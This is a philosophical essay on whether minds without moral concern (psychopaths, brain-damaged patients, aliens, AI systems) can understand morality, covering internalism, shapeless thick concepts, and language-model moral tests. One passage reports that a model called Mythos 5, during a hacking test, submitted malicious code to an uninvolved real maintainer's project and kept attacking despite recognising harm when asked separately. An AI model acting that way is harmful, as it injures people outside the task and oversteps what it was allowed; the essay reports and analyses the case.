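Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and remorse, and a readiness to manipulate people. Researchers usually measure it in prisoners with a checklist developed by the psychologist Robert Hare, which gives a score from 0 to 40.

Early evidence that psychopaths don't understand morality came from a test designed for children. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that children as young as three will say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Psychologists call rules like the one against talking conventional and rules like the one against hair-pulling moral.

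In a study published in 1995, James Blair gave the test to ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of secure psychiatric hospitals. He told them short stories about children who broke rules. In some, a child hit another child or smashed a piano, and in others, a boy wore a skirt to school or a child walked out of the classroom without permission. Blair asked whether each act was wrong, why, how serious it was, and whether it would still be wrong without a rule against it. The other inmates drew the distinction that young children draw, but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths were also much less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

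Treating hitting and talking in class alike looked like a failure to understand morality, because people who do this seem to have memorised a list of prohibitions without seeing why some matter more. On Blair's theory, children learn the difference because other people's distress upsets them, and a child who isn't upset by it can't tell which rules are about hurting people.

But the psychopaths made the opposite mistake from the one this theory predicts. If they saw every rule as a convention, they should have said that hitting was fine once the teacher allowed it. Instead they said that talking in class was wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed in order to get out. That is plausible, but the other inmates presumably wanted to get out too, so this motive alone may not explain why the psychopaths answered differently.

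Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed an earlier test so that offenders could not make a good impression by calling every act wrong. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of acts and told them that half were wrong independently of any rule. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

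Levy thinks the offenders in the later study were in effect predicting how normal people would classify the acts, whereas Blair asked inmates for their own opinions. An anthropologist can predict which foods a community will call polluting without believing that any food is. Telling the offenders that exactly half the acts belonged in each group also helped them a good deal. Intelligence accounted for much of the difference in their results, and those who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist did somewhat worse.

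Levy thinks psychopaths may be very like Hare's amoralist, who has learned which acts people call "wrong" but doesn't believe they are wrong. He predicts that psychopaths with nothing to gain by lying would deny that some of the rules against these acts bind them at all, which researchers could in principle test. An internalist would infer psychopaths' disbelief from their lack of motivation, but Levy doesn't.

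Levy also doubts that the moral/conventional test measures moral understanding in general. Boxers can give each other permission to punch, and parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour is probably worse than pinching someone. A person who believes that acts are wrong because God forbids them thinks that morality depends on an authority, but it would be absurd to conclude that he doesn't understand morality.

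Other researchers have tried to separate what psychopaths know from what they accept. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) questioned 222 male offenders for *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but their support for loyalty, authority and purity was not lower. Someone can know that a society values fairness without supporting it. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a study that asked some people whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The link with psychopathy seemed to involve both people's own standards and their beliefs about what society accepted.

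In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) gave 102 students a set of dilemmas of the kind that typically involves harming one person to save several. For each dilemma, they asked whether the act was acceptable and whether the student would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. An externalist would expect this pattern, though the study measured students' predictions about hypothetical situations, not criminals' actions.

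Psychopaths may still have a gap in their moral understanding. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies of volunteers from the general public. People high in psychopathy judged it more acceptable to frighten others, but their judgments about physical injury were nearly normal. Everyone learns rules against injuring people, but there are fewer explicit rules about frightening them. People probably have to judge whether frightening someone is acceptable by imagining that person's fear, which psychopaths are bad at.

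A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between psychopathy and moral judgment. Even at the top of that range, psychopathy would account for 4% of the variation in people's answers. Many of the studies used dilemmas about killing one person to save several, and accepting the killing doesn't necessarily show a misunderstanding of morality, since utilitarians accept it too. The results make it hard to maintain that psychopaths have a general inability to tell right from wrong.

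The studies don't refute internalism, however. Internalism requires only that psychopaths feel *some* motivation when they make sincere moral judgments, and nobody has shown that they feel none. An internalist can also adopt Levy's view that psychopaths are reporting other people's morality. But the studies did remove one source of independent support for internalism, the apparent finding that the people who care least about morality also fail a simple test of understanding it.

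### Caring that stops in adulthood

Psychopaths may never have learned morality in the ordinary way. Adina Roskies (2003) therefore thought that better evidence against internalism came from people who had learned morality normally and later suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain.

The best-known patient, EVR, was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour when he was 35. Afterwards his intelligence was still well above average, and he gave sophisticated answers to standard moral dilemmas. But he lost one job after another, went bankrupt and divorced twice. Antonio Damasio and his colleagues found that patients with this kind of damage hardly sweated when they looked at disturbing pictures, unlike other people.

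Roskies reasoned that these patients still have the moral concepts they had before, use moral words correctly, and have no reason to lie. She took the missing skin response, along with their behaviour, as evidence that their moral judgments no longer motivate them. If so, they make sincere moral judgments without motivation, and internalism is false. She anticipated the reply that the patients are irrational, but thought internalism would be too weak to be interesting if it exempted everyone irrational.

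Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) disputed nearly every part of this. The dilemmas are about what a character in a story should do, while internalism is about someone's judgment of what she herself ought to do now. A patient who can discuss the story may not form that judgment when his own landlady asks for the rent. Sweating is also poor evidence about motivation, since most people who return a library book on time do so calmly. And the patients don't consistently behave immorally. They manage their own interests as badly as anyone else's, which suggests a general trouble with decisions rather than a special indifference to morality. EVR, for example, once listed many sensible ways to handle a social problem and added that he still wouldn't know what to do.

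That remark seems to count heavily against Roskies. A man who can't act on his judgments about his own savings doesn't show that moral judgments in particular can fail to motivate a competent agent. She is right, though, that the patients keep talking sensibly about morality for years after their feelings have changed, and it would be strange to say that EVR stopped knowing what "cruel" means on the day of the operation.

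The age at which the damage occurs seems to matter. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had suffered similar injuries before they were sixteen months old. Both lied and stole without remorse, and unlike EVR they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. Perhaps people need certain feelings to learn morality but can keep much of what they learned if they later lose those feelings. Two patients are weak evidence, though, and a mind that learned about morality from books might not need the feelings even to learn it.

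### Clever minds with other goals

Yudkowsky and Soares's maker of titanium cubes illustrates what Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which makes his orthogonality thesis compatible with internalism. He points out that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a mind might plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. An internalist and an externalist would both expect a brilliant paperclip maker to make paperclips, though the internalist would call it morally blind and the externalist might call it an amoralist.

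Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) object that people who fear such a machine rely on two different notions of intelligence. The thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. But a machine able to outwit all of humanity would need general intelligence, which lets a mind consider any question relevant to what it is doing. Such a mind could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, and it would be odd if it could think about everything except that.

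The objection shows that a very capable mind could probably question its goals, but not what it would decide. The mind needs some standard for judging goals, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will approve of its goal. Street's Caligula keeps his values after reflection for the same reason. Müller and Cannon's point is stronger against a mind with conflicting goals, because that mind would have to give something up, though not necessarily the goal humans would like it to abandon.

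An existing AI system has shown a gap between its answers and its actions. During a hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test (UK AI Security Institute, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in simulation, adding varying amounts of evidence that the maintainer was real (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). With more evidence, the model more often answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often.

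A model's correct answers to questions about harm can be poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task. But this doesn't make Mythos 5 an amoralist, who judges that an act is wrong *while* doing it. The researchers asked their questions outside the task, and during the attacks the model's written reasoning often classed the maintainer as simulated, on bad grounds, or didn't mention harm at all. Similarly, a landlord might tell a survey that cold flats make people ill and then, when the boiler broke, assume without checking that his tenants were away.

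The gap doesn't show that the model fails to understand harm, either. Plenty of drivers know that speeding kills people and still speed when they are late. But a model could also give the right answer only because it has learned how people talk about harm, as Levy suspects of psychopaths, and its behavior in the test would look the same.

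## Can an outsider work out what morality requires?

A mind that doesn't care about morality could still study it. In ChrisHallquist's 2013 thread, Carinthium described an amoral being that takes moral codes into account to predict what humans will do, and Vaniver thought he could model a paperclip maker without coming to want paperclips. Both cases involve an outsider, meaning a mind that studies a moral outlook without sharing its concerns. An outsider's success would depend on what she is trying to get right.

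Suppose an outsider joins a regiment in 1820 whose officers fight duels over their honour. She could succeed in three ways.

- She predicts which remarks the officers will treat as insults.
- She extends their concept of honour correctly to new cases, even when the officers get one wrong. If the colonel overlooks a rich friend's sneer at a widow, she sees that by the regiment's own standard he should have demanded an apology.
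- She knows whether anyone ought to fight duels at all.

A bookmaker only needs to predict what the colonel will do, and would bet on him letting his friend off. Carinthium's amoral being also needs only predictions. An adviser who interprets the code for the officers has to understand honour well enough to correct the colonel, but even the best interpreter in the army might not know whether duelling is wrong.

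### Modelling a concern without having it

Vaniver wrote that while a neutral mind models a paperclip maker, it "is interested in paperclips" and not in human morality. If that were literally true, the mind would no longer be neutral. And if it modelled a burglar and a householder at the same time, it would have to want the burglary both to succeed and to fail.

A chess player routinely does much the same thing. Playing White, she looks for Black's best reply before she moves, so she has to judge positions by how good they are for Black. If she finds a brilliant reply, she is dismayed. She uses Black's aim to predict the game but doesn't adopt it as her own. A mind has a concern if that concern guides what it does, and only represents one if it uses it to work out what somebody else will do. So Vaniver's model is consistent if the interest in paperclips belongs to the mind he is modelling.

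An outsider has to find out what a concern is before she can represent it. This is easier for the chess player, because anyone can state Black's aim in a sentence. The officers couldn't do that for honour, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody could write out everything humans mean by "right".

### The heap of 91

The Pebblesorters in Yudkowsky's story can't say what makes a heap of pebbles correct, but a visitor might work it out. Suppose she sees them keep heaps of 7, 11, 13, 23 and 29 and scatter heaps of 8, 9 and 15. She guesses that they want prime numbers. When their leader Biko proclaims a heap of 91 correct, she divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and knows that he is wrong. His own people take centuries to find this out.

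Here, predicting what the Pebblesorters would say and applying their concept give opposite answers. In Biko's day, the best prediction was that they would call a heap of 91 pebbles "correct", because his admirers were making more heaps of that size. The visitor can predict this and still know that the heap is incorrect.

The small heaps don't prove her guess, though, because every number from 7 to 48 that can't be divided by 2, 3 or 5 is prime. A visitor who had seen only small heaps could conclude that the Pebblesorters want numbers without those three divisors. This rule fits everything she has seen, but it also allows 49, 77 and 91, so under it Biko would have made no mistake.

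To choose between the rules, the visitor has to look at how the Pebblesorters change their minds. Their rejection of 91, and later of 1957, looks like a correction, but the Heap Relativists in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* say that treating "13!" as a good argument against 91 is just another convention. So even in this easy case, she has to judge which changes of mind were improvements by the Pebblesorters' own standard.

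One commenter on the story argued that a superintelligent AI would easily see that the Pebblesorters meant primes, even if they hadn't seen it themselves. An AI told to make "correct" heaps would then never build one of 8 or 1957. This is plausible for primes, since the rule is short and any competent mathematician knows it. Morality would be similar if it required only, say, producing the greatest total happiness. An outsider with a good way of measuring happiness could then correct people who had cared about right and wrong all their lives.

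### Concepts without a shape

Most moral words don't seem to follow a rule like that. Philosophers call concepts such as *good*, *bad*, *right* and *wrong* thin. They call *cruel*, *tactful* and *courageous* thick, because people who use them seem to describe something and evaluate it at once. In an example from *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011), a reviewer who calls a film bad tells readers less about it than one who calls it dull and perfunctory.

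On one view, a thick concept such as tact is a description with a verdict attached. In the simplest version, an act is tactful if it has some descriptive feature T, and it is good because it has T. An outsider could then learn to recognise T and leave the verdict to other people.

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell suggested that the things an evaluative concept applies to may have nothing in common that anyone could pick out in non-evaluative terms. Philosophers now call concepts like this shapeless. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* traces the label to Simon Blackburn.

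Suppose a nurse withholds a letter addressed to a patient. That seems cruel. If he faces a heart operation in the morning and the letter is full of abuse, perhaps she is being kind. But if his chances of surviving are also poor, the letter is from a daughter who hasn't written for twenty years, and he would rather have her abuse than nothing, it seems cruel again. An observer who tried to define cruelty by listing plain features would have to keep adding clauses, and even if the list were complete, she couldn't know that it was.

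McDowell used this idea against non-cognitivists, who think moral claims don't purport to report facts. Blomberg (2007) reconstructs McDowell's reasoning in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People who call acts cruel are applying a real concept. They can get it right or wrong, and they can go on in the same way from one case to the next.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, they can do this only because the word tracks a plain feature that is there whatever anyone values.
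3. An observer could then learn which acts have the feature, and apply the word to new cases, without even trying to understand why the community objects to them.
4. For at least one real moral concept, no observer could do that.
5. So that concept tracks no plain feature, and non-cognitivism is false.

McDowell uses the outsider's failure as one premise in an argument about non-cognitivism. He supports this premise mainly by asking whether anyone could plausibly always single out the plain feature. Blomberg thinks this leaves the argument resting on a contestable intuition. The nurse's letter makes the intuition vivid but doesn't prove it, because if there were only a million ways of being cruel, a very patient observer could list them all.

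McDowell's premise is also weaker than people sometimes think. He accepted that someone could master a community's concept without sharing the community's admiration for the acts it applies to. He doubted only that anyone could master the concept without trying to make sense of that admiration.

### Replies to McDowell

R. M. Hare saw no problem for the observer. He imagined himself as a hard-bitten man who can recognise the qualities that people call kind but doesn't value them. He thought he could still predict that people would call a new person kind, even if that person's qualities were slightly different. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes there are plain qualities for the hard-bitten man to recognise, which is what McDowell questioned. Blomberg also thinks Hare has more to prove than McDowell, because Hare needs every thick concept to have a shape, while McDowell needs only one that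 doesn't.

A. J. Ayer would have rejected the first step. He thought moral concepts were "pseudo-concepts", and that people who use them are expressing feelings, not making judgments that could be correct or incorrect. On his view, an outsider could predict which acts people will condemn, but she could not learn the correct way to extend their concepts to new cases, because there would be no correct way to do so.

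Blackburn rejects the second step. He thinks people can apply a moral concept consistently even if the things it covers don't form a single kind. Consistency requires only that "it worries us if we cannot draw distinctions when we react differently". A magistrate who fines one shoplifter and lets another go should be able to point to some difference between them, but she doesn't need a formula that covers every shoplifter.

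Blackburn therefore doesn't need to show that the observer would succeed, and he accepts that she would fail with some concepts, such as *funny*, *gross* and *divine*. He thinks *cruel* and *courageous* do have a shape, because people have to be able to teach such words and to tell each other what sort of conduct to expect. If he is right, an outsider would be better at judging what is cruel than what is funny. The nurse's letter suggests that even *cruel* is very hard to apply in some cases, but many others could still be obvious.

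Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that moral concepts must all have a pattern. They begin with how plain information changes people's minds. Someone hears that a man broke a promise and thinks he did wrong. She learns that he broke it to save a life and changes her mind, then learns that many more people died as a result and changes it back.

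*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) presents their chief argument as starting from the platitude that a word applies to things because of how those things are. They think a moral concept without any pattern would violate this platitude. They also argue from the way people learn words, which bears more directly on the outsider. People learn the word "kind" from a limited number of examples and then apply it correctly to new ones, so they must have picked up something that the examples have in common.

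This common element may be complicated. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common and are linked only by overlapping similarities. Suppose that chess and draughts share one feature, draughts and tennis share a second, and tennis and skipping share a third. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would say that all four still have in common that each has at least one of these three features. Someone who has grasped this common element can apply it to a game she has never seen, which she couldn't do with just a list of the four games.

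Tsu is not persuaded. Jay Garfield objected that people could learn such a pattern only if it were fairly short and clear, yet nobody has managed to write one down, even for games. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that people often can't describe what they have learned. Most of us, for example, can't say how we recognise our friends' faces. But Tsu thinks they still have to explain how anyone learns a pattern so complex that nobody can state it.

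The argument from learning shows that something in the examples guides human learners, but not that the same examples would guide any learner. A child learning the word "cruel" already minds being hurt, laughed at and left out. She may need very few examples because she is working out which of the things she minds the word covers. An outsider who minded none of them could generalise differently from the same examples, like the visitor who thinks the Pebblesorters dislike only the divisors 2, 3 and 5.

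### Williams's observer

Bernard Williams took a position between Hare and the view that only insiders can understand. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he wrote that an insightful observer who doesn't share people's values can still learn to anticipate how they use a concept. But she has to "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point", meaning what they care about when they use it.

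Blomberg complains that nobody has clearly explained how grasping the point of a value differs from accepting it, if grasping the point takes more than learning a plain description. An example from gardening helps a little. Nettles, couch grass and a self-sown oak can all be weeds, and a poppy is a weed in a wheat field but not in a flower bed. A botanist who looked only at the plants would never find what weeds have in common, because that depends on what gardeners and farmers are trying to do. Once she knows their aims, she can spot a weed as well as anybody, even if she prefers nettles to roses.

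If *cruel* is like *weed*, an outsider needs to understand human concerns but doesn't need to have them. Väyrynen's work supports the comparison. He argues that if evaluative concepts are shapeless, so are many other kinds of concepts, for reasons unrelated to value. The physical states that count as pain in different creatures, for example, may have nothing else in common. If so, shapelessness alone doesn't prevent a mind without moral concerns from understanding morality.

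But the botanist has concerns of her own. She knows what it is like to want something and be thwarted, so she can imagine the gardener's irritation. A neutral mind, which values nothing, would have no such experience. It might still manage as the chess player does, by calculating what would serve an aim that isn't its own. But it would first have to identify that aim, and Williams's observer does that by imagining what it would be like to care. The observer therefore shows that a mind can understand a concern it lacks, but not that a mind with no concerns at all could do so.

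### Davidson on finding values in others

In "Expressing Evaluations", a lecture published in 1984, and in later essays, Donald Davidson argued that we must assume a creature shares many of our values before we can credit it with any.

Suppose someone hands an alien a bowl of soup, and a scientist watches him pour it on the ground. He may dislike soup. He may like soup but think this bowl is poisoned, or he may be making an offering to his ancestors. The scientist can explain what he did with almost any desire if she assumes suitable beliefs, and with almost any belief if she assumes suitable desires. She can't ask him until she understands his words, and she can't understand those without some idea of what he believes and wants. Davidson thought she could get started only by assuming that the alien is right about most ordinary things and mostly wants things that she thinks it makes sense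 to want. She can discover that they disagree about soup or ancestors, but only if they agree about most other things.

If Davidson is right, nobody could recognise a creature as having values wholly unlike their own. So an outsider who studies us would need to have a good deal in common with us to interpret us as valuing anything. Without that, she might still forecast our behaviour by tracking causes, as meteorologists forecast storms. She could then win Carinthium's kind of bet without knowing that we cared about one another.

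But the agreement Davidson needs may not include anything moral. Readers easily understand the Pebblesorters, though their only ultimate value is correct heaps of pebbles. In the story they eat, mate and run an economy, but believe the only justified reason to do so is to sort more pebbles. We can make sense of a Pebblesorter who runs from a fire, because nearly anyone with plans for tomorrow would run. Shared logic, beliefs about fires and ways of pursuing goals could provide most of the background the scientist needs. Davidson's argument limits how strange an intelligible mind can be, but it allows a mind that is sensible about everything except how to treat others.

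### Do aliens mean what we mean by "right"?

An outsider might find that an alien people has a word that works like "right", but would still have to decide whether it means the same as ours. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised this question in the early 1990s with a story about Moral Twin Earth.

They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain a liquid with a different chemical make-up, which the inhabitants call "water". Putnam thought their word has a different meaning from ours because they use it for a different substance. So if one of them says "water isn't H₂O", she isn't contradicting anyone on Earth.

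Some moral realists, notably Richard Boyd, thought that moral words get their meaning in a similar way, from whatever property regulates how people use them. Horgan and Timmons supposed that good consequences regulate our use of "right", and imagined a Moral Twin Earth where certain duties regulate it, whatever the consequences. The twins feel slightly more guilt than we do and slightly less sympathy. Suppose a human says it is right to break a promise to save five lives, and a twin says it isn't. On Boyd's theory they are talking about different properties, so they don't disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one says the bank is closed and the other, talking about a river, says the bank is muddy. Horgan and Timmons thought it obvious that the human and the twin do disagree, and concluded that the theory is mistaken.

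If they are right, an outsider could discover exactly what regulates our use of "right" and still not know what the word means. Their story also gives a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's claim that humans and Pebblesorters are answering different questions. The twins' "right" seems to mean the same as ours because they use it to settle what to do, and Pebblesorters use "correct" the same way. If that use is enough to give the words a shared subject, humans and Pebblesorters do disagree when humans want to keep a hospital's equipment and Pebblesorters want to melt it down for pebbles.

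David Plunkett and Tim Sundell replied in 2013 that people can disagree even when they mean different things by the same word. Suppose two councillors argue over whether a converted van is a "home". One uses the word for any place where somebody lives, and the other only for buildings. Each may be speaking the truth in her own sense, but they still disagree about which sense the council should use when it gives grants to people without homes. The human and the twin may disagree in the same way, in which case Boyd's theory could still be correct about what each of them means.

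This is a good defence of Boyd, but it doesn't settle whether the outsider should side with the human or the twin. She could know what each of them means, apply both words perfectly, and still have to find out whether to break the promise.

### What language models can do

Language models let researchers test how much of morality a system can pick up without a human upbringing. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to rate 464 scenarios that people had already rated for how moral they were. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, which is very good prediction, though some of the scenarios and ratings may have been in its training text. The result is also evidence only that the model can predict people's moral judgements, and a system that agreed as closely with the Pebblesorters in Biko's time would have called the heap of 91 correct.

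Later researchers tested whether language models' answers changed with the wording. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing when a rule conflicted with a better outcome. In a second experiment, the researchers phrased the same choice so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most of the models, unlike the human participants, leaned toward "no" either way, so rewording the question could reverse their advice. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed many answers.

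Someone who has grasped a moral concept doesn't change her mind about a killing because of the label on it. Failures like these suggest that the models were good at predicting verdicts on familiar questions but less good at applying the concepts behind those verdicts to new questions. People are also sensitive to wording, but not usually to wording as trivial as this.

Daniel Kilov and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested something closer to McDowell's worry. They compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers, scoring each on whether they identified the morally relevant features of a case, weighed those features sensibly and noticed when they needed more information. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on the short, tidy stories that earlier researchers had used. But several did significantly worse than the ordinary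 people on new stories that Kilov and colleagues wrote, in which the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones.

The writer of a tidy story has already left out whatever doesn't matter, so the reader has less to work out. Marcello Guarini's experiments twenty years ago had the same limitation. He trained small neural networks to classify cases of killing and letting die, and they could classify new ones, but he had described each case to them by its actors, motives and consequences. McDowell's observer has to pick out the relevant details herself. If she sees a nurse, a letter, a vase of tulips and a clock, she has to work out that the tulips are irrelevant.

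In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to make such tests harder. They distinguish giving acceptable answers from giving them for the relevant reasons, and recommend cases that a model is unlikely to have encountered before. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A model that relied on surface resemblance might wrongly call this incest and miss the questions the case does raise about the child's family.

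The models that Cheung, Oh and Kilov tested are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may no longer make these mistakes. If a newer model passed every test, that would be strong evidence that a system can extend human moral concepts to unfamiliar cases, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could.

Unlike McDowell's observer, who has to start from the plain features of acts, a language model starts from an enormous amount of writing by insiders. They have already sorted acts into cruel and kind, argued about the hard cases and explained their reasons. Companies then train the model further on the kinds of answers people prefer. So it has a partly human-like origin, whether or not it cares about anything, and its success might depend on help that a visitor from another planet would never get.

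Its failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Cheung and her colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training had probably caused the preference for inaction and for answering "no". If so, those errors reflect how companies trained the models and are weak evidence of what a mind without human concerns can understand.

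The Pebblesorters' writings from Biko's time would include a great deal of praise for the heap of 91. A model trained on all of those writings could predict the Pebblesorters' opinions very well. To determine that the heap was incorrect, it would have to divide 91 by 7 instead of relying on what they said about the heap.
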